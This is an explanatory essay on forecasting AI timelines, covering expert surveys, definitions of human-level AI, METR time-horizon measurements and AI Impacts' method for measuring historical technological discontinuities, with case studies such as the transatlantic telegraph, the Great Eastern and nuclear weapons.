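# Historical evidence on technological jumps and the forecasting of AI timelines

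## What is being forecast and what counts as evidence

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, how it will get there and what will follow. Government officials, investors and AI laboratories plan around these estimates. Forecasters call an estimate of the timing an AI timeline, and it usually gives probabilities over many years instead of a single date. Machines with the general ability of a person would have no precedent, so the evidence about them has to be indirect. Two very common kinds are case studies of how older technologies progressed and surveys of AI researchers.

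Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that there is no established way to forecast AI well, so forecasters have to combine several noisy methods. These include extending past trends, comparing AI with similar events, applying economic models and pooling the opinions of markets, professional forecasters and subject experts. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and acknowledge as a weakness that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but forecasters of human-level AI have had no comparable feedback.

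### Three separate questions

People who argue about the future of AI often conflate three questions: when AI will reach a given capability, whether it will get there by a jump or by steady steps, and how good or bad the effects will be. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, covers timing, speed and consequences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, announces the results of the 2024 round.

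An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. One person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and think it will arrive suddenly, while another expects it in 2030 after a run of small, predictable improvements. Either can be hopeful, afraid, or both. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Records of old ships and bridges are evidence about suddenness, but not about whether the result will be welcome.

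Forecasts also differ in which event they date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it spreads into products and workplaces; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, and economists tend to forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gap between invention and effect can be long. Productivity gains in American manufacturing, for example, trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. The gap could be shorter for AI because software spreads over the internet, and ChatGPT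 had 100 million users within two months.

### Trends, distributions and base rates

A metric is anything people can measure repeatedly on the same scale, such as the length of a commute in minutes. A trend is the pattern a metric follows over time. If a child has grown six centimetres a year for three years, parents who buy next winter's coat a size too large are extrapolating that trend. In AI, the metric is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems.

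A probability distribution shows how likely each possible outcome is. Someone waiting for a parcel might give it a 10% chance of arriving by Monday, 50% by Wednesday and 90% by the following Monday. Wednesday is the median of this distribution, because the parcel is as likely to arrive by then as after. "Median" also means the middle item in a ranked list, such as the third-tallest of five children, and this causes some confusion in AI forecasting. A "median of 2047" can be the year in which one pooled distribution crosses 50% or the middle respondent's answer, and these can be different years.

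Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, much like those in the parcel example, and fitted a smooth curve through them. Their pooled forecast from 2023 was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. Citing only the 2047 date omits most of the forecast, including the 10% chance by 2027, which matters for near-term precautions.

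A reference class is a group of past cases judged similar enough to the one at hand. For a couple planning a new kitchen, it might be their neighbours' kitchen renovations. A base rate is how often something happened within that class. If seven of ten neighbours finished late, the base rate of lateness is 70%, and the couple should start from that figure before considering what is special about their own builder.

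### Why jumps matter for dates

AI Impacts calls progress discontinuous when it arrives abruptly and well ahead of the past trend, and it measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose AI systems score 40 out of 100 on a test and gain two points a year. Extrapolation puts a perfect score thirty years away. If a new method in year five lifts the score from 50 to 100 at once, the extrapolated date is twenty-five years too late. Forecasters could not have predicted the jump from the earlier scores, which were still on trend at 48 in year four.

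Something like this has happened. Before 1858 a message crossed the Atlantic no faster than a ship could carry it. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the first telegraph cable then delivered a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of transatlantic messages. An analyst with perfect records of ship speeds would have been wrong by two millennia. (Someone who knew about the cable project would have done rather better, which is a reason to look at more than the trend line.)

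The mere possibility of jumps changes a forecast too. In the example of the test with thirty years to run, if each year carries a 1% chance of a jump big enough to finish the job, the chance of a jump before the thirty years are up is about 26%. The median date stays the same, because the trend will more likely than not run its course, but about a quarter of the probability now falls on earlier years. At 3% a year, the chance is about 60%, and the median falls to year 23. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore give different dates only because they disagree about how often technologies jump.

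AI Impacts tried to measure how common jumps were in past technologies, to get a base rate that evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower. It looked for cases that seemed abrupt, which is likely to overrepresent jumps, so it treats the frequency it found as a loose upper bound.

Extrapolation can also fail because of a rate change, which is a lasting change in how fast a metric improves. AI Impacts estimates that the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Forecasters usually get more warning of a rate change than of a jump, because the steeper slope shows up in the data before the metric reaches the target. The usual argument for expecting a rate change in AI is that AI systems could do AI research, which would produce better systems sooner, and those systems would speed up the research further.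 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that the best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023.

Whether progress has jumped can depend on the metric. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly while overall performance climbs steadily. For instance, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

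### What would count as human-level AI

A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing how the forecast event is defined. Grace and colleagues used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and leave aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

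Respondents' pooled 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, about seventy years after their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap is surprising because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they say it looks like a framing effect to the extent that the two terms describe the same event. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by the wording of a question rather than by a difference in belief.

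Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions. The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work". Other forecasters use a much higher standard, comparing AI with the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

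A system without a body might do everything a person can do at a screen, from accounts to legal drafting to programming, better than people and at a tenth of the price. If screen work makes up most economically valuable work, this system would be AGI by OpenAI's wording. It would not be HLMI or bring about FAOL, because it could not do physical work such as wiring a new house. House wiring was one of the tasks in the 2023 survey, and respondents expected it to be seventeen years before AI could do it. If the system had hands but cost a thousand dollars an hour to run, it might match people at every task and still be too expensive to count as HLMI.

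The same label can refer to different thresholds. In their chapter on definitions, Sarma and colleagues define HLMI using an older wording from Müller and Bostrom, under which machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is far easier to satisfy than the definition Grace and colleagues used, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues then apply the easier definition to the seventy-year gap, which was based on the stricter one. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question told respondents to disregard. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft and the researchers checked it, but this may not be the source of the errors. The safest way to find out what a date refers to is to read the question that respondents were asked.

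### Who tracks AI progress, and how fast it has moved

Besides AI Impacts, a few organisations produce most of the figures in this debate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Metaculus is an online platform that pools the predictions of many forecasters. Epoch AI gathers data on AI models, chips and data centres, and its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The AI Futures Project produced the widely read scenario "AI 2027". METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, and its best-known metric is the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% version as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability.

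By that measure progress has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the last figure could lie anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched the new record, according to *AI #195* (Zvi). METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's caveats: the true factor could be anywhere from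 1.3 to 3, it applies to well-defined tasks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Progress has lagged on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

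## How to measure a jump in a technology's progress

Calculating how many years a jump is ahead of the old trend takes one line of arithmetic. Nearly all the disagreement comes from earlier decisions about which metric to use, which records to trust and what the old trend was. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers made those decisions as of December 2019. Their methods had varied somewhat over the previous several years.

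### From a suggestion to a number

AI Impacts started by collecting about ninety examples from questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a bounty, which Discover Magazine reported as $50 to $500 for a strong case. Some people suggested a technology, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others a trend, such as building heights.

The researchers then had to choose a metric. A cotton gin removes the seeds from cotton, and a better one might raise the amount a worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or change the number of injuries. The researchers wanted metrics that somebody cared about, but they also needed historical figures, and in practice the available data often determined the choice.

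Next they listed the record value at each date. If the evidence put a record somewhere between 10 and 12, they wrote down 10. If progress came at some unknown point between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. This avoids overstating that record, but it can exaggerate the next jump, because a rise from 10 to 20 is bigger than a rise from 12 to 20.

To define the past rate, a researcher looks only at the records before the new one and decides whether they follow a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage each year. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases and rarely tries anything else. The researcher also decides when the current trend began. The past rate is then the average between the first and last records in that stretch, and there must be at least two of them. For a linear trend, the formula is:

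years ahead = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has a jump of zero years.

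For an exponential trend, equal percentage gains should count equally, and logarithms do this:

years ahead = log(new value / last value) / log(1 + yearly growth) − years elapsed

Yearly growth is expressed here as a fraction, so 3% is 0.03, and the logarithms can use any base. Suppose the metric in the example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which at 600 units is also 2 units. The rise to 800 then equals 86 years of growth, and the jump shrinks to 81 years.

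AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than 10 years, calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and calls those of 100 years or more large. The last step is to judge whether a jump is robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted a jump as robust only if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier records, so a jump has to be bigger to pass when the trend is noisy or patchy. Most of the jumps the formula picked out failed this test.

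### A worked case: the 1987 superconductor

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance once it is cold enough. Physicists found the first one, mercury, in 1911. It superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity was 35 K. In 1987 a ceramic with the formula YBa2Cu3O7 superconducted at 93 K.

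AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the past rate of progress at 0.41 K a year, based on a rise of 30.8 K (from 4.2 K to 35 K) over 75 years. The new material added 58 K, equal to 141 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of about 140 years.

An exponential curve through the same two endpoints grows by 2.9% a year and puts YBa2Cu3O7 only about 34 years ahead. Whether the discovery was a large jump or a moderate one therefore depends on the choice of curve. The straight line fits the records better in this case. The 1941 record was 16 K, and the line gives 16.5 K for that year, while the exponential gives about 10 K.

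A jump also changes the past rate against which later advances are measured. Later in 1987 another ceramic reached 105 K. At the old rate, its extra 12 K would have equaled 29 years of progress, but AI Impacts lists it as a 10-year jump. That matches a past rate of 1.17 K a year, the average since 1911 once the 93 K record is included. Over the following years the record rose by 5.7 K a year, and at that rate the original 58 K jump equals only about ten years of progress. Grace therefore thinks the discovery is better described as the start of a faster trend.

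### How the choice of curve decides the result

The SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was a passenger steamship about six times the size of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record of the sizes of ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest ships. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

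The navy's record for ship size rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year, measured in tons of cargo capacity under an old British formula. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons. Growing from 3,853 tons to that size at 0.43% a year would take 419 years, and only three years had passed since 1855, so the jump was 416 years. Measured by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, the jump was 407 years.

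But the percentage growth rate of naval ships had been rising, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted the records well. This hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. Since the curve passes every possible ship size by then, a ship launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years ahead of it, however large the ship is. By displacement, the figure is 13 years. The navy's own HMS Warrior was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend but is only nine years ahead of the hyperbola.

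Grace is unsure how to interpret this, and both curves have problems. The hyperbola fits the earlier data, but it implies an infinitely large ship in 1869, when in fact no ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. The exponential averages over two centuries, so it understates how fast ships were growing by the 1850s. If the trend starts in 1839 instead, growth is about 1.4% a year and the jump is roughly 130 years. That is still large, so the ship was probably a real outlier, but "400 years" is far more precise than the evidence allows.

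A trend's starting date can matter as much as its shape. AI Impacts found no jumps of ten years or more in land speed records when it drew one straight line through all of them, but it found four when it split the records into several shorter trends. Those jumps were 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

Hindsight also complicates the measurement. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes describing what happened from estimating how wrong a forecaster would have been at the time. Later voyages show that steamships' crossing times had been improving linearly, which puts the first non-stop transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. But the trend looked exponential to people then, so their forecasts would have missed by much less. AI Impacts mostly chose description, to avoid guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought, so its figures were not generally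 meant to measure forecasting errors.

### Other choices and how they go wrong

AI Impacts classifies its metrics by subject (technical, meaning a physical quantity such as light intensity, or product, industry or society) and by how close they come to measuring what people want. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but is not the point of the activity. A performance proxy, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, roughly measures the point. A value proxy, such as the price of books, also takes account of cost. Jumps in features are the easiest to find, and product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all other metrics. Jumps in features also mean the least. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Value is also harder to measure, so some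 jumps in it may have gone unnoticed.

The size of a jump is calculated by dividing the gain by the past rate of progress, so when that rate is tiny, even a small gain looks huge. According to Grace, the tallest structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years before Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. At the earlier rate, one extra metre equalled 875 years of progress, so adding a single course of large stones could have produced a "large discontinuity". Djoser's pyramid would still be remarkable because it was nearly five times as tall as anything before it. If the past rate is zero, the formula gives infinity, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside the first step of any metric that starts from nothing, such as the number of scooters of a new brand.

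When early records are missing, two small steps can look like one big one. Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 comes out 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, while two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 each come out more than a thousand years ahead. AI Impacts suspects that the thousand-year figures only reflect how little is known about earlier gins. The data points in its book production series are fifty or a hundred years apart, so the series can easily run a century ahead of its trend by chance.

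A record shows what somebody managed once, which may be far from what the typical product could do. The records set by the Great Eastern and the first transatlantic cable are good evidence of what was technically possible in 1858, but poor evidence of what a merchant could buy. The Great Eastern never filled its holds, and after years of losses its owners sold it to a company that laid telegraph cable. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to carry 98 words. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

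A metric with an entry requirement can make years of ordinary progress appear as a single jump. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic, for example, includes only machines that can make the crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it could not fly far enough to compete. Planes then improved for sixteen years without appearing in the data. When one first crossed non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

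AI Impacts sets its cut-offs in calendar years, but ten years of progress is a gain of about 10% in a metric that grows by 1% a year and about a millionfold in one that doubles every six months. The cut-offs therefore include small surprises in slow technologies and exclude huge ones in fast technologies. This matters for AI, where some metrics grow very quickly. A reader who commented on one of Nuño Sempere's studies, described below, calculated that an AI project ten thousand times as expensive as its rivals would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend of the time, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate jump.

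The size of a jump also depends on the scale of the metric. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if AI capability is proportional to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step was in line with earlier ones.

### Sempere's independent attempt

Nuño Sempere took up the question from AI Impacts' list of suggested research projects and gathered his own data. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* he agrees that the Great Eastern was a jump, but puts it at about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. The two numbers measure different things. Sempere looked at the length of passenger ships and counted the years until another ship was longer, which was 41. His method needs no assumption about the past trend, which is an advantage when the trend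 is so hard to determine. But nobody can apply it until something else has beaten the record, and a ship that loses money may keep its record for decades only because nobody wants to copy it.

He also studied the time it takes to travel round the world, and calculated each jump on two scales.

| Year | What changed | Years ahead, counting days | Years ahead, counting percentage changes |
|---|---|---|---|
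| 1586 | Later voyagers followed the first two explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft replaced ships | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

A straight line is a poor forecast here because it would soon have predicted negative journey times, even though Gagarin's flight fell almost exactly on it. Unlike a straight line, the percentage scale also gives the same answer whether one records the journey's duration or its average speed. Sempere is most confident about 1931, because his records are best between 1870 and 1961.

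His second study, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, drops the formula. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged whether its progress had jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not, and he called 12 of the jumps big. Nobody compiled the list with jumps in mind, so it is a fairer sample than AI Impacts' cases, but the results depend heavily on one person's judgment. In his data file, *Added techprior database* (2020), he counts aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts' airspeed records contain only one jump, of 19 years, in 1956.

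Sempere also thinks that AI Impacts' robustness test excludes too much, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. Grace left it out because prices had apparently fallen about as far not long before, when paper replaced parchment, and because the price data are poor. Both positions are defensible, since a jump that fails the test may well have happened even though the surviving figures cannot show it.

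### Checking someone else's claim

A reader who meets a claim that some technology leapt decades ahead can test it in a few minutes:

- Find the new record, the previous one, both dates, and the value and date at which the trend supposedly began. Without these six figures there is nothing to check.
- Do the sum with a straight line and with percentage growth, then repeat it with a later starting date. If the answers run from 11 years to 400, quote the range.
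- Count the records before the jump, and look for a missing rival in any long gap just before it.
- Write down the gain as a multiple too. "Twice as good" and "300 years ahead" can describe the same event.
- Look up the price, and whether ordinary customers had the thing five years later.
- Check whether the newcomer had been improving for years outside the metric, as aeroplanes had.
- Look at the records that came afterwards. If they carry on at a steeper slope, the rate changed, and the old trend is no longer a guide.
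- Find out whether the example came from a search for jumps, as AI Impacts' cases did.

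## What the historical case studies found

As of its last substantial update in April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Most of these rest on thin or noisy records. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large.

### Counts and rates

| | All | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
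| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Discontinuities outnumber events because the researchers often measured the same kind of progress in several ways. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times because it set records for the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure then in existence.

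Columbus's second voyage to the Americas, in 1493, shows why so many of the jumps fail the robustness test. It was much quicker than his first, and the formula puts it 1,465 years ahead of the trend. But crossing times vary with luck, his crew had learned from the first trip, and this time he was deliberately sailing there. The voyage involved no new technology, yet it accounts for three of the 39 large discontinuities because it appears in the figures for passengers, messages and military payloads.

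On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one every thousand years, which implies about a 10% chance of at least one in a given century. If AI Impacts instead pools the years of all its metrics, the rate of discontinuities is only about 0.02% a year, but the pool includes thousands of early years with hardly any data.

Measured by progress instead of time, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of an average trend, though they made up only 1.4% of its new records. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38% of progress. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the team then found many in places where it was not particularly looking.

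### The ten clearest jumps

Grace's post of April 2020 names the ten events behind the large robust jumps. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' case studies.

| Event | Date | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
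| Second working transatlantic cable | 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
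| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace's list dates the missile to 1958, but her text puts the first successful test, of the Soviet R-7, in August 1957, which matches AI Impacts' data. The Great Eastern is the least secure entry, because its 400-year jump shrinks to about a dozen years if ship sizes were growing hyperbolically.

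The events have little in common. The George Washington Bridge was a jump in span length because its designer trusted an unconfirmed theory that a long deck's own weight would steady it. Long suspension bridges usually had stiffening trusses and spans about 60 times the deck's thickness, while this one had no trusses and a span about 350 times the thickness. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, may not reflect any sudden advance. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

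She also understates the altitude record before the gun, giving it as about one mile against the gun's 25. AI Impacts' altitude table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres (about 4.5 miles) in 1803. The gun reached 42,300 metres, at most six times the earlier record.

Nine of the ten events happened after 1850. Better records may explain part of this, because AI Impacts calls a jump robust only when the earlier data are good enough to show a trend. Robust jumps do not seem to have become more frequent recently. Counting five smaller ones, of between 10 and 100 years, nine robust events have occurred since 1900, seven of them by 1960.

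### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. It rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, starting with gunpowder. Then Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, this jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier exponential rate, and other reasonable readings of the trend give more than 3,000. The 4,500 figure slightly understates the gain, because it is based on the weight of the whole nuclear bomb, while the figures for conventional bombs include only the explosive material.

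Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, the nuclei of atoms, whereas conventional explosives release energy by rearranging chemical bonds. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear energy is typically about a hundred thousand times greater than chemical energy for the same mass. Nothing falls in the gap of about a thousandfold between the most energy-dense chemical source and the least energy-dense nuclear one, so chemists could not have crossed it by improving TNT a little at a time.

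AI Impacts thinks the energy gap explains the size of the jump more directly than the chain reaction, which people often cite. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to sustain itself, which explains why half the material does not make half a bomb. Two other circumstances may have contributed to the jump. By the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already well worth building on a huge scale. The United States then spent more than $20 billion in today's money on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

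The gain in cost was much less clear. These are AI Impacts' rough estimates, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including the cost of developing them | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The comparison overstates the relative cost of atomic bombs, because the conventional figures cover only the explosive and not casings, fuses or other parts. There is also no long price series from which to calculate a jump. Still, nothing suggests that the first atomic bombs provided explosive power cheaply. They did let one aircraft carry the explosive power of thousands of tons of TNT, and if the 2013 estimate is roughly right, that power became cheap later.

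### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events are records for crossing the Atlantic. The first was the telegraph cable of 1858. Telegraphs already worked on land, but this one required an insulated wire along more than 4,000 kilometres of seabed (AIhub, *From the telegraph to AI our communications systems have always had hidden environmental costs*, 2025). The fastest ships needed about nine days to carry a message. The cable transmitted one from Queen Victoria in sixteen and a half hours (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*), but its signal soon deteriorated until it failed.

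The eight-year wait for a replacement had more to do with money than technology. The public lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind all five attempts to lay a cable, could not raise enough capital until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after his crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. In 1866 the Great Eastern laid one that lasted. This cable was so much faster that the jump from the first cable is almost invisible on Grace's graph. It comes out 1,335 years ahead of the past trend, even with the first cable included in that trend.

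AI Impacts expected a jump here because the metric is narrow. A record for messages sent over any distance would have included land telegraphs and, before them, chains of signalling towers, so the cable would have stood out less. The 140-character message length, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary, also favours the cable, which sent short messages quickly but long ones very slowly.

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic, taking about 16 hours to fly a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland. They were competing for a cash prize from the *Daily Mail*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their average speed at 106 knots and the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually for sixteen years, but those gains entered the transatlantic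 speed record all at once, when a plane had the range to cross without stopping. A few weeks earlier, another aircraft had crossed in stages, covering more than half the ocean in about 15 hours on its longest leg, but the whole journey took over ten days.

Later aircraft produced smaller jumps, of 19 years in 1938, 25 in 1945, 19 in 1973 (Concorde) and 21 in 1974. Ocean liners had improved far more smoothly, with a single ten-year jump between 1841 and 1909. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and AI Impacts sees this as weak evidence that a metric is less likely to jump when people work hard to improve it. Liners may also have improved more smoothly because they were all refinements of one technology, whereas the later records include the first jets and the first supersonic airliner.

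The intercontinental missile also had to pass a threshold of range, which required a very high speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it starts out fast. Grace calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. Any missile that could make the crossing in the 1950s would therefore beat the aeroplane record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. The shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Someone tracking the speed of rockets as well as aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, but it could not have been predicted from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

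### Tall structures

Starting with Djoser's, Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids within about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, and nobody exceeded the tallest pyramid's height by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

At 300 metres, the Eiffel Tower was 77% taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. Its open lattice of wrought iron was new for a tower, but Eiffel was familiar with it from his work on railways and scaled it up enormously, as Ott explains in a History Channel article.

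The size of this jump depends on what counts as the previous record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. The first figure is so large because the all-time record had barely risen since the pyramids. If the tower's gain of 131 metres equals 10,000 years of progress, the past rate was about 1.3 centimetres a year.

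The height of the tallest standing structure fell when the tall medieval spires were damaged and nobody replaced them, and nineteenth-century builders then quickly regained the lost height. The record rose from 147.3 metres in 1874 to 169.3 in 1884, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's extra height would have taken 59 years, and subtracting the five years that had passed since 1884 gives AI Impacts' figure of 54. Grace considers only the 54-year jump robust, so the Eiffel Tower is not on the list of ten.

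Definitions can also create jumps. The Singer Building of 1908 and the Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 were each more than 300 years ahead of the trend in building height. Both were much shorter than the Eiffel Tower, which does not count as a building because people do not regularly occupy it.

### Famous inventions that did not jump

American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, but not abruptly enough to count as a discontinuity, despite penicillin's reputation as a miracle drug. The largest departure from the trend in deaths was equivalent to only five years of progress. It came around 1940, and in June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. AI Impacts does not fully understand this early fall, though a national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and no single year's change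 exceeded four years of earlier progress. However, the case data start in 1941, which leaves very little earlier trend for comparison.

Among patients who finished treatment, penicillin may not have cured syphilis more often than the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth. A 1962 review by Willcox, on which AI Impacts relies, reports cure rates above 90% for the older treatment and about 85% for penicillin in its early years, though a cure may be defined differently in the two figures. But the older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. If these figures are right, the share of all patients cured rose from under 25% to about 85%. Neither the death rate nor the cure rate among people who finished treatment would show this increase directly.

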